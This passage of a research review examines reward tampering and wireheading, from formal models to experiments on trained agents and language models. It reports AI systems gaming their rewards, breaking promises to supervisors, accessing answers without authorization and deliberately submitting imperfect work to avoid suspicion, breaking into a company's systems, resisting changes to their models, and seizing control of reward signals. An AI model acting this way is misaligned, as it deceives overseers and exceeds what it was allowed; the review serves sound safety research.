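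The intended task takes two moves, one up and one to the right, which push the diamond into the goal area. A standard agent does better by its own measure if it covers all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then walks to the goal area. It then sees a diamond on every visible tile, although the real diamond hasn't moved.

### One sensor or two

In this gridworld, the agent and the reward function share a sensor, so an agent that covers the sensor also loses sight of the real rocks and diamonds. The diagram shows this drawback as a path from each observation through the agent's next action to a later reward. Everitt and colleagues, following Ring and Orseau, point out that the agent's need for information somewhat restrains tampering. If the agent and the reward function have separate sensors, this restraint disappears, because the agent can falsify what the reward function receives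 and still see the world clearly.

Suppose the manager has a 1 per cent chance at each step of coming to replace the robot's program, and the robot can always hide in time, without losing reward, if it sees her. If the robot has its own camera, it can tape a photograph over the ceiling camera, watch the door, and expect a total reward of nearly 1,000 over a thousand steps. If the ceiling camera is its only sensor and the photograph stays up, it will not see her coming and can expect only about 99. Mopping earns an average of 0.6 per step, or about 600 in total, so the robot with one sensor does not cover the lens.

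This restraint depends on how far ahead the robot plans. Over ten steps, the blind robot expects a total reward of about 9.5 and the mopping robot 6, so a robot that plans only ten steps ahead tapes up the photograph even if it blocks the robot's view. With these figures, mopping becomes the better choice only beyond about 110 steps. A robot that could take the photograph down occasionally to look around might do better than either. A shared sensor therefore makes tampering less attractive but doesn't rule it out.

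A far-sighted agent has a reason not to tamper if doing so would blind it, but an agent with a second sensor can tamper and still see. Among agents that plan well over long periods, the ones that tamper are therefore probably the ones that can still see threats coming, unlike the familiar picture of a self-deluding agent that has blinded itself. The cleaning robot is one example, since it has its own sensors as well as the ceiling camera. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent is another, since it can use the box to overwrite only its reward.

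### Rewards for a whole history

Designers could try to isolate or encrypt the reward process, but Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to find a way around most defences. They instead look for ways to design rewards so that the agent would gain nothing by falsifying them.

One option is to base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations instead of the latest observation. In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed agents of this kind, called "observation-utility maximizers". They evaluate their interaction history with their own utility function, so they don't depend on an outside reward signal. Everitt and colleagues show that if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, then a history-based reward function exists that avoids input tampering (Claim 7). The history shows whether the agent has followed that policy so far, and the function can give reward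 only while it has. In the gridworld, it would reward an agent that goes up, goes right and stops.

A designer who knew the right policy in that much detail could program it into the agent directly. A useful reward function would have to reward a completed task however the agent went about it. The cleaning robot's reward function might give no more reward once the history shows the robot raising its arm to the lens, but the designers would have to foresee every other way of spoiling the picture. Using the history is also not enough. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent calculates its utility only from the observations in its history, and it still uses the box.

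A history-based function cannot penalize an agent that has already replaced it with another, so designers would have to combine it with one of the methods for preventing reward-function tampering.

### Utility from a model of the world

Hibbard started from the way people avoid deluding themselves. As he wrote, his dogs were out of sight, but he was confident that they were in the kitchen, and because he could not hear them, he believed they were resting. He judged how happy they were from his mental model of the house, not from what he could see. Watching a film would change what he saw and heard but not what he believed about the dogs.

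An agent with a model-based utility function works in two steps. It first uses its history $h$ to find the most probable program $q$ for its environment. It then uses that program to estimate what it cannot see, and calculates

$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z),$$

where $z$ is a possible history of the program's internal states. For the robot, $z$ could include whether the floor was clean at each step.

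In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, the world contains a bit that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent receives a utility of 1 whenever its guess from the previous step matches the bit. It normally observes the bit directly, but it can replace the observation with any value, which gives it a simple delusion box. An agent that compared its guesses with its observations could make them match every time.

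During a training period, Hibbard's agent learns that if it overwrites its observation for a step or two and then stops, the earlier value returns. Something other than the observation must therefore have stored that value, and the agent's utility depends on this stored bit. If the agent only watches, it guesses the bit correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it overwrites its observations permanently, it loses track of the bit and averages 0.5, so it refuses to delude itself.

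This agent refuses the box because the bit changes unpredictably, so the agent keeps needing information about it. Hibbard notes that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic world would no longer gain anything by observing it. False observations would not raise its utility either, so it would be indifferent to the box.

He acknowledges that he has given examples and not a general proof. There is also a practical difficulty: the designers must write the utility function before the agent has learned the model that the function refers to. They can specify something like "John Smith is healthy" and rely on the agent to match this to something in its model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. The agent could also match the specification to the wrong thing. If the robot matched "clean floor" to the camera's picture, it would have a reason to tape up the photograph.

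Everitt and colleagues developed Hibbard's proposal into belief-based rewards. Many planning agents keep a belief state $B_t$, a summary of their history that they use to predict what comes next. The designers give this summary to the reward function instead of the raw observation, so the reward is $R(B_t;\Theta^R)$. Suppose the robot tapes up the photograph without mopping and still believes, with 95 per cent confidence, that the floor is dirty. If the reward is the probability the robot assigns to a clean floor, the robot gets 0.05, whatever the photograph shows.

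The reward function has to interpret the belief state correctly. One predictive model might represent 90 per cent confidence in the first of two states as $(0.9,0.1)$, and another might represent the same belief as $(0.1,0.9)$. If the agent changed from one model to the other, the same reward function would encourage the opposite behaviour. The agent might therefore also have a reason to influence the predictive model.

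The results resemble those for tampering with the reward function. An agent that plans for changes to its predictive model may have an instrumental goal to preserve that model (Claim 8). Since further training also changes the model, such an agent might resist learning. An agent that ignores future changes has no instrumental goal to influence the model (Claim 9). Both claims assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the predictive model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

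Even then, Claim 9 doesn't guarantee that the agent will do the task. If the reward function misinterprets some belief states, the agent can exploit the error by getting into one of them. An agent that leaves its predictive model alone at least keeps encoding its beliefs in the same way, so designers could in principle learn to interpret them. In practice this may be hard, especially if the belief state is the internal state of a neural network.

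The belief state must also contain information about the task. Training a model only to predict observations doesn't require it to track anything that will never affect them. In the second gridworld, the agent can clear its lens by trying to add a fifth picture, so its model has to track where the real diamond is to predict what the agent would then see. If the pictures were permanent, predicting observations might not require tracking the diamond.

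A belief state cannot contain more information than the history it summarizes, so a history-based reward function can capture any task that a belief-based one can, though belief states are more convenient. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining belief-based rewards with an agent that judges the future by its current reward function and ignores later changes to that function. Under their assumptions, this agent has no instrumental goal to tamper with either its reward function or the function's inputs.

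### Reward as evidence

Designers who can't write down a suitable utility function might have the agent learn one. Dewey also described "value learners", which start with a pool of possible utility functions and use their observations to judge which are most probable. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* applies this idea to reward signals by having the agent treat each reward as evidence about an unknown utility function and try to maximize that function instead of the reward.

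The forum post *Value learners and wireheading* argues that Dewey's agents cannot wirehead in the traditional sense, because the process that updates their utility function is abstract, not physical. Their probabilities determine in advance which actions and observations can change what they value. However, an agent that cannot alter its updating rule may still choose the evidence it feeds into that rule.

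The value reinforcement learning paper gives an example with a chess-playing agent. The agent thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that losing is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 in either case. The agent can choose which position to reach and can also fix its reward sensor at 1. If it fixes the sensor and loses, it will observe a reward of 1 in a lost position. This reward is consistent only with losing being worth 1, so the agent will become certain that losing is good. It expects a value of 1 from this plan and 0 from the neutral position, so it loses on purpose.

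The updating rule worked as the designers wrote it, but it treated the reward as valid evidence even though the agent knew it had tampered with the sensor. A value learner is safe from this kind of self-delusion only if its rule discounts evidence that the agent has falsified. The paper proves that without some such protection, an agent that learns from reward assigns every action the same value that a standard reward-maximizer would.

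The paper's remedy restricts what the agent may do. Let $B(r\mid s)$ be the probability that the agent will observe reward $r$ in state $s$, and $C(r\mid s)$ the probability that the true utility of $s$ is $r$. The agent may take an action only if

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

for every reward and for every state that the action might lead to. Losing with the sensor fixed at 1 fails this test, because the agent is certain to observe a reward of 1 but thinks there is only a one-third chance that a loss is worth that much. Losing with an honest sensor passes. It is worth $\tfrac23(-1)+\tfrac13(1)=-\tfrac13$, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

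This restriction adapts a principle from *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015), which deals with agents that steer what they learn to value. The principle is that choosing an action should not, on average, change the agent's beliefs about which utility function is correct. The reinforcement learning paper compares this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change your belief about whether there is milk inside, though seeing the milk should. Holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes would break the rule.

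In a toy experiment, agents chose among 20 states, each combining one of five conditions of the world with one of four settings of the reward sensor. The standard agent always chose a state in which the sensor reported the maximum reward of 3. The restricted agent formed its initial beliefs about utility from two states with accurate sensors. In most versions of the experiment, the restriction then allowed it to choose only states with accurate sensors.

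The test compares probabilities, so it can miss some delusions. If the two utility functions for chess were equally likely, a sensor that swapped 1 and −1 would pass the test, because each reward would still appear half the time after a loss. The agent would then learn the wrong function. It would gain nothing by installing such a sensor, but it might install one by accident.

The theory covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. The designers also need to identify some states or actions they know are free of delusion, so that the agent's beliefs about utility start out consistent with its beliefs about reward. Some of the utility functions in the pool might also assign high utility to self-delusion itself, for example to any state in which the sensor always reads 1.

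### When the agent cannot tell which rewards are false

An agent might also come across a false reward by accident. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* describes a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. The paper models such cases as a corrupt-reward Markov decision process. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$, and a corruption function $C_s$ turns this into the observed reward:

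$$\hat R(s)=C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

In the shower, $C_s$ returns 1 whatever the true reward is. Where the sensor works, it leaves the reward unchanged.

The robot knows only the observed rewards. It may suspect that the high reward in the shower is false, but the reward it gets for baking cakes could equally be false. If every combination of true rewards and corruption functions is possible, the robot can't learn anything about the true rewards from the observed ones. The paper measures performance by regret, the amount of true reward an agent misses compared with the best policy. In this general case, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

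Limiting the number of corrupt states does not solve the problem. The paper considers an agent that uses observed reward only as evidence and tries to maximize the true reward. This agent tends to settle on whichever observed value seems the best sign of a high true reward if it has no way to learn which states are corrupt. If that value occurs in a corrupt state, the agent may stay there and receive almost no true reward. Value reinforcement learning seems open to the same failure, because the argument for it assumes that the reward sensor is accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. The robot in the shower did not intend to interfere with its sensor.

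In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so nothing can contradict a false reading. The paper proposes "decoupled" feedback, which lets the agent learn about the reward of one state while it is in another. Suppose the robot knows that at most one room in the house is corrupt. It observes a reward of 1 while standing in the shower. It then asks people in the kitchen and in the hall about standing in the shower, and both answers indicate a reward of 0. If the shower reading were true, the kitchen and the hall would both have to be corrupt, so the reading must be false.

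When at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing that reward from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states. With three corrupt states, observations from seven different states are enough, because at least four of them are true. The paper suggests that agents could get this feedback from stories, which can describe any situation, or from careful human evaluations in a laboratory where the sensors are known to work. Watching what people do is less reliable, because their actions mostly give information about states near the agent's own.

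Cross-checking works best against faulty sensors, because their errors depend on where the agent is. If people are wrong about the shower, they may give the same wrong answer in every room. The result also applies only to an agent that tries to maximize the true reward. An agent that maximized the reading on its own sensor could learn that the reading in the shower was false and still stay there.

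If an agent cannot cross-check, designers can make it less likely to choose a corrupt state. A "quantilising" agent picks at random from all the states whose observed reward is above some threshold, instead of going to the highest. In the paper's gridworld test, several tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. A standard Q-learning agent got an average observed reward of 0.92 but an average true reward of only 0.01. With a threshold of 0.8, the quantilising agent averaged 0.92 observed and 0.77 true, though its true reward varied widely between runs. This method works when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, but the agent does not specifically avoid the corrupt tile and sometimes ends up on it.

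### The same intelligence with another objective

The value reinforcement learning paper defines a standard agent and a utility agent in a way that makes them easy to compare. For an action $a$, they calculate

$$V^{\mathrm{RL}}(a)=\mathbb{E}[r\mid a]\qquad\text{and}\qquad V_u(a)=\mathbb{E}[u(s)\mid a],$$

where $r$ is the observed reward, $s$ is the resulting state, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average according to the agent's own beliefs.

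The two agents can have the same beliefs about what their actions will do, consider the same actions and have the same computing power. The standard agent values tampering with its sensor because doing so makes $r$ large. The observed reward does not appear in the utility agent's formula, so tampering gains that agent nothing unless $u$ itself assigns value to a tampered sensor. More intelligence would help the utility agent see that a delusion box was useless, while making it easier for the standard agent to find one.

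Self-delusion therefore follows from what an agent maximizes, not from intelligence itself. The paper makes a similar point with the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which gives a person convincing delusions but leaves that person useless to the real world. The standard agent would enter the machine, but the utility agent would not. This doesn't mean anyone knows how to build a safe utility agent. Each design needs something that may be hard to supply, such as a correct utility function or a reliable way to read the agent's beliefs.

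*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* also distinguishes reward-maximizing agents, which may wirehead, from agents that value states of affairs. It suggests that a reward-maximizer may be unable to become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware. Such an agent would neglect its survival because it lacked a model of itself, not because it had deluded itself. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent does take account of its own code when it plans, and it both uses the delusion box and protects that code.

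## Do trained systems behave as the models say?

The agents in the formal models plan as well as their beliefs allow. Engineers usually build real systems with a learning algorithm that adjusts a neural network so that behaviour followed by high reward becomes more frequent. The resulting system may contain no plan, no horizon and no representation of its own reward. The models could therefore be right about which behaviour earns the most reward but wrong about what a trained system does. In one recent experiment, for example, the best available policy tampers and does the task, but the agents trained in the same setting did almost nothing useful.

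### A reset button worth 0.75

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents in small grid rooms. In the first task, DoorKey, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal at step $t$ gave a reward of $1-0.9t/640$, which is close to 1 for a quick solution.

The agent also had three "needs", which were numbers between 0 and 1 for exploring, picking things up and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew a little at every step. Each new view lowered the need to explore by 0.1, and picking up the key or opening the door cleared the need for that action. Metoyer defined the agent's "drive" $D$ as the sum of the squares of the three needs. The agent gained extra reward whenever the drive fell and lost reward whenever it rose. Designers often add such rewards to guide an agent through the early steps of a task it would rarely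 complete by chance.

In some runs, an action with no other effect reset all three needs to zero. This is reward-input tampering, because the needs are the reward function's inputs.

The agent cannot gain much from the reset. Whatever it loses while its needs grow is what it gets back when they are relieved, so over an episode of $T$ steps only the first and last values of the drive matter:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\bigl(D_t-D_{t+1}\bigr)=D_0-D_T\le D_0=3\times 0.5^2=0.75.$$

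An agent that pressed the reset at every step would get 0.75 the first time and nothing afterwards. An agent that never reaches the goal therefore can't earn more than 0.75 in total, however it combines tampering with other actions. This limit also holds if later rewards count for less.

To check whether solving the task earns more reward, Metoyer searched for the shortest solution in each of 200 room layouts. The median was 17 steps, for which the task alone gives a reward of 0.976. Metoyer then added a reset on the first step and, where it helped, another just before the goal. With rewards discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, the best of these routes earned at least 1.462 in every layout, nearly twice what an agent could get by tampering and ignoring the door.

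The best of these routes still includes one or two resets. A press on the first step collects 0.75 at once, whereas the relief from the key and the door comes later and is discounted. If the needs grow quickly, a second press clears what has built up on the way. But the key and the door would have relieved most of the drive anyway, so the presses add little. In a simplified version of the task, tampering added 0.012 to the total when needs grew by 1/160 per step and 0.048 when they grew by 1/40. An ideal agent would press the button and then open the door.

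### What the learners did

Metoyer's agents learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes an action more frequent when it leads to more reward than expected. Each training run lasted two million steps. The agents learned to solve DoorKey in 71 of 80 runs without the reset and in 2 of 80 with it. They learned a second task, fetching a ball from behind a locked door, in all 20 runs without the reset and in none of the 20 with it.

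The agents that failed acted almost at random rather than pressing the reset button constantly. In DoorKey, their policies had an entropy, a measure of randomness, of between 1.84 and 1.94, while a uniformly random choice among the seven actions scores 1.95. They picked up the key in 73 to 92 per cent of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent. They pressed the reset on 6 to 10 per cent of steps when needs grew slowly, which is less often than chance, and on 19 to 27 per cent when needs grew faster. Metoyer summarises the result by saying that PPO "fails to learn the task", which is more cautious than saying that it learns to tamper.

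Yet these agents collected 93 to 96 per cent of the 0.75 that tampering could provide. Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. A random agent presses the reset on about one step in seven, or 91 times in a full episode, which is enough to keep its needs low throughout. It therefore gets nearly all of the extra reward without learning anything. Successes at the goal are rare at first, and the frequent small gains and losses from the needs may obscure them. Without the reset, the agent must find the key and open the door to relieve its needs, so the same reward guides it towards the goal.

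If this is right, making random presses expensive should help, and it did. Metoyer charged the agent a price for each press, in the setting where needs grew slowly:

| Price per press | Runs that solved the task | Median episode length | Median share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 635 steps | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 627 steps | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 35 steps | 1.0% |
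| 1 | 20 of 20 | 22 steps | 0.0% |

In the simplified task, the ideal agent stops tampering once the penalty per press exceeds 0.0114. The learners still failed at 0.01, just below that threshold. At 0.1, a random agent that pressed 91 times would lose 9.1 in exchange for at most 0.75 of relief, so the penalty strongly discourages pressing from the start. All 20 runs solved the task at this penalty, although 7 still pressed at least once per episode and learning was slower than without the button. Metoyer had predicted that only about 3 would succeed.

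That failed prediction is some evidence that Metoyer reported the results fairly, as is the admission that 9 of 23 registered hypotheses were not supported. But this is a preprint by a single author. Metoyer recorded a cryptographic fingerprint of each file of predictions from the third round onwards, though nobody outside the project can confirm when the fingerprints were made. Metoyer calculated after the experiments that solving the task earns the most reward. Almost every run used the same PPO settings, including the one that controls how strongly the algorithm encourages random behaviour. With a different value for that setting, agents might learn to use the button sparingly and open the door.

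### Tampering before and after learning a skill

Easy tampering can stop an agent from becoming competent, because the agent has to learn to open the door from the same reward that the reset disturbs. An agent that already knows how to open the door can press the reset and carry on. In Metoyer's experiment, 77 runs reached the goal early in training and later failed. Only 7 had partly learned the task before they declined. The rest had reached the goal by accident and never learned to get back to it.

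The difference matters for the claim that self-deluding agents neglect their survival. Metoyer's failed learners would probably be bad at defending themselves, but only because they were bad at everything. A developer would normally discard such a system long before it had any resources to lose. The formal models describe an agent that acquires its skills first and finds a way to tamper later, and this experiment does not include one. Also, nothing in the rooms threatened the agents or their access to the button.

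Language models come closer to that case, because they arrive at reinforcement learning with skills from earlier training. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting studied models that grade their own work. They first stated a condition under which tampering beats honest work. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, a tampering action $a_w$ is available in every state and always yields 1, and no honest action yields more than $r_{\text{task}}<1$ on average. With a discount factor $\gamma$, tampering forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. An agent that takes one honest action $a$ and tampers from then on gets at most $r_{\text{task}}+\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference in value is therefore

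$$Q(s,a_w)-Q(s,a)\ge 1-r_{\text{task}}>0.$$

If the agent can always get a reward of 1 without honest work, and honest work never gives more than 0.6 per step, the agent forgoes at least 0.4 on each step of honest work, however far ahead it plans. In Metoyer's reset, a reward of 1 is not always available, because a press gives no reward if the agent has only just pressed. It is always available to a model that grades itself and receives that grade as its reward, since the model can give itself a 1 at every step.

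Africa and Ting trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. Training lasted 500 rounds. In one condition, the model's grade for its own answer was its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but the reward came from an external measure of the answer's quality. The prompts were the same in both, so any difference in the grades should come from the model's control over its reward. In a third condition, the model received the external reward and did not grade itself.

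The effect was largest on summaries. When Llama's reward was the grade it gave itself, the reward rose to about 0.95, while the measured quality of its summaries was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under external rewards. The gap between average grade and average quality reached 0.92 on summaries but only about 0.20 on film reviews, where right and wrong answers are clearer.

The 0.92 gap overstates the effect of tampering. Models whose grades had no influence on their reward still overrated their summaries by about 0.55, so control over the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the gap. The poor quality of Llama's summaries is also only weak evidence that tampering makes a model stop pursuing its task. Good summaries earned no reward in that condition, so training did nothing to preserve the ability to write them. Mistral still got 75 per cent of its arithmetic right while inflating its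 grades, because writing down a high grade does not interfere with an existing ability to add.

Both models were small, and they could tamper simply by writing a grade of 1, which takes no planning. The experiment does not show whether either model represented the grade as its reward or had only learned to write high numbers.

### Planners, snakes and movable blocks

The results of older demonstrations also depended on whether the agent planned or learned. The approximate AIXI in Aslanides's maze chose to delude itself, but it was built to compute the value of future reward. In 2019, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami used the same software to illustrate a taxonomy of wireheading in "partially embedded" agents, which can affect some of their own parts. Such demonstrations confirm that an agent built to plan for reward behaves as the theory predicts, but they can't show that training would produce such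 an agent.

In 2018, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir worked out the conditions under which an agent trained by Q-learning in the video game Snake would develop what they called an addictive policy towards a drug-like reward.

In 2020, researchers at DeepMind built REALab, a simulated world in which the agent's feedback passes through blocks that the agent can push. The agent can therefore tamper with its feedback through an ordinary physical act, which the designers do not have to label as a special move. The same group proposed a remedy called decoupled approval, in which the agent takes one action but asks for feedback on another, chosen independently. Pushing the blocks still corrupts the feedback, but that feedback is about the other action, so it does not systematically make pushing more frequent. Decoupled approval changes the learning process itself, whereas the designs in the previous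 two sections mostly change what a planning agent has reason to do.

### Language models and their graders

Work on tampering by language models begins with *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious gaming. Some of the models later altered their own reward, though in well under 1 per cent of trials.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested newer models on text versions of an older set of gridworlds. One of these gridworlds, Tomato Watering, has a feature that closely resembles a delusion box. The agent earns observed reward for tomatoes that look watered, and it can make every tomato look watered by stepping on a particular tile. A hidden score counts the tomatoes that are actually watered.

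| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Highest possible (approximate) | 55 | 15 |

Three of the four models got reward that did not come from watering. But none behaved like an ideal tamperer, which would have collected close to 55. The prompts did not mention the goal or how the reward worked, so a model could have stepped on the tile without knowing that it was deceiving itself.

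Another of the gridworlds, which tests whether an agent will let people interrupt it, produced a score that misleads in the other direction. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got about the highest possible hidden score, but when Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning, they found that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect. It walked onto the tile and, once shut down, concluded that it had picked the object up.

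Further training did not fix these problems. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters directly on observed reward in several of the gridworlds, and the gap between observed and hidden reward widened. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early, and they settled on it before finding a safer one. Metoyer regards this as the closest parallel to the failed door-openers. But in at least one of these gridworlds, the exploit earns more of the reward the model is trained on, whereas Metoyer's agents settled for less reward.

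In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI designed a test of whether a model acts on its beliefs about reward, which the experiments above do not show. The "grader" is the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. When the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that seeks high scores from the grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what the developers intend. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what a model believed about the grader and observed whether its behaviour changed too.

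They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and company leaders who prefer the opposite style. The second copy's documents reversed the two preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies could not simply imitate an example. If $R(G_f,D_{\neg f})$ is how often a copy shows style $f$ when it believes that the grader wants $f$ and the developers don't, the test measures

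$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader. Models sometimes recognize a statement of the grader's preference in a prompt as a test and give the answer they think the testers want, so the researchers did not rely only on such statements. They checked the method on models they had trained to please a grader, users or company leaders. It identified the right target in most cases, but on three of four sets of tasks it failed to show that the user-pleasing model preferred users to graders.

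They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of reinforcement learning and without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones, whether its opponent was the users, the company's leaders or an invented European law. This increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the gap changed much less.

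A second experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its coding task only by using the tool. The table gives the share of trials in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed that the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
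| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The researchers found a similar pattern in a task where the model could succeed by falsifying a report. They considered other explanations, such as later versions absorbing the documents better, and concluded that none accounted for the change. In a separate comparison, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 percentage points to 86.

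Following a grader's preferences is not yet tampering, and the test gives the model no chance to change the grader. Højmark and colleagues also present evidence that comes a little closer to tampering. On tasks designed to bring out such behaviour, versions of o3 opened or searched for the grading program in up to a third of trials. The researchers also cite Anthropic's report that its model Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to a task's correct answers and then handed in a deliberately imperfect solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". That takes skill and some attention to what other people will notice, and Metoyer's near-random agents lacked both. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Outside investigators concluded in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,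 reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

### Does a trained system pursue reward at all?

The formal models assume that the agent maximizes reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that training will probably not produce such an agent. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He writes that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", by which he means that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it rather than giving the system a goal.

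Suppose that a person rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. When the reward arrives, the robot's network has been processing rubbish and bins, so training strengthens the routines for recognizing and moving them. The robot may later learn that the button causes these changes, but Turner sees no reason why it should want to press the button, since it has never been rewarded for thinking about it. A robot that by then cares about tidying might even avoid the button, because pressing it would make the robot care about pressing buttons instead of tidying. Such a robot would reason like the agents that judge the future by their current reward function, although its designers did not build this reasoning in.

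Turner also rejects an argument from optimality. Some learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the most reward, but the proofs require the agent to try everything. If those proofs applied to people, he writes, a person would inevitably travel across the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug. A sensible agent will avoid some experiments, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. He accepts that AIXI would take over its reward, since it maximizes reward by definition, but he doubts that real training approaches AIXI in the limit.

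His argument covers algorithms that directly adjust a policy, including PPO and REINFORCE, the algorithms used by Metoyer and by Africa and Ting. Their results fit his account of what reward does. Metoyer's agents cannot have been reward optimizers in any useful sense, since they gave up more than half of the available reward. Early in training, when needs grew quickly, they pressed the reset on as many as 71 per cent of steps, as expected if reward had simply strengthened the pressing that preceded it. Likewise, a language model can learn to write "1" because reward has followed writing it, without reward becoming its goal.

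But this shouldn't reassure a designer much, because tampering did damage even though the agents had no desire for reward. Turner anticipated part of the problem. He advises that if an agent might press the button by accident while exploring, the designer should keep the button away until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do. Metoyer's agents had access to theirs from the first step.

The o3 results are harder to reconcile with his prediction. If the later versions had only learned habits such as finishing coding tasks, new beliefs about the grader should not have changed their behaviour so much. In the condition where the grader rewards honesty, the documents also described company leaders who wanted the task finished at all costs, and keeping the promise meant failing the task. The late version kept its promise in 91 per cent of trials. It gave up completing the task for what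 it believed would be rewarded, which resembles the choice in Turner's definition.

The resemblance has limits. Models also learn to keep promises for other reasons, and the researchers suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general, since the early version broke promises less often than before under both beliefs. Their definition of reward-seeking also includes a model that pleases its grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Such a model might stop pleasing the grader once that no longer served its purpose, and it would have no use for a delusion box.

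Turner wrote that starting from a pretrained language model changes the agent's initial computations in a way he had not yet analysed, so language models could behave differently from the robot in his essay. The robot has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen, but a language model has already been trained on text about rewards, graders and tests when reinforcement learning begins. If it reasons about what a grader is likely to check and the answer then scores well, training can strengthen that reasoning. The o3 versions wrote such reasoning in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts on the tasks designed to elicit it.

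Whether a trained system values reward affects what it would do after tampering. The argument that a self-deluding agent protects itself assumes the agent values its future reward and plans for it. A system that presses a button out of habit has no such reason to defend the button or keep itself working. The late versions of o3 are closer to the agent in the formal models, because their beliefs about reward influenced what they did. But the experiments tested those beliefs only within single tasks, and a system can pursue a good score on its current task without valuing later reward.

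## Would a self-deluding agent give up resources or seek them?

An agent that values later reward has a reason to protect its code, as Ring and Orseau argued in Statement 6. But protection can require few resources. The self-deluding robot in the earlier example only moved from the office to a storeroom, and took nothing that anyone else needed. By contrast, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would take control of its reward signal, and would then compete with people for the energy to keep that signal secure.

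### Two explanations of one number

Their example starts with a "magic box" (unrelated to the delusion box) that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The display is always right, so what follows is not the result of a badly chosen measure. A camera photographs the display, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the number as its reward.

The agent has to work out how its actions affect its reward, and at least two hypotheses fit everything it has seen. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen calls them the distal and the proximal model. In the distal model, the reward equals the number on the display, while in the proximal model it equals the number the camera captures. The two numbers are the same as long as nothing comes between the display and the camera.

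The agent can test the distal model against the proximal model with a piece of paper. Suppose the display shows 0.4 and the agent holds a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal model a reward of 1. The agent receives 1, because the camera sends that number down the wire, so a single trial refutes the distal model. No trial can refute the proximal model, since every number that reaches the agent comes through the camera. The agent may therefore conclude that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and, as Cohen and colleagues write, "no observation can refute that".

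Designers could try to teach the agent that such rewards don't count. They might hold papers in front of the camera themselves and press a button each time to mark the reward as false. But the proximal model would still fit the evidence if it added a clause saying that reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. Cohen thinks that enough such complications might make the proximal model too complex for the agent to ever consider, and he would like to see researchers try. Under AIXI's prior, a clause that took twenty extra bits to write would cut the model's weight to about a millionth of its previous value.

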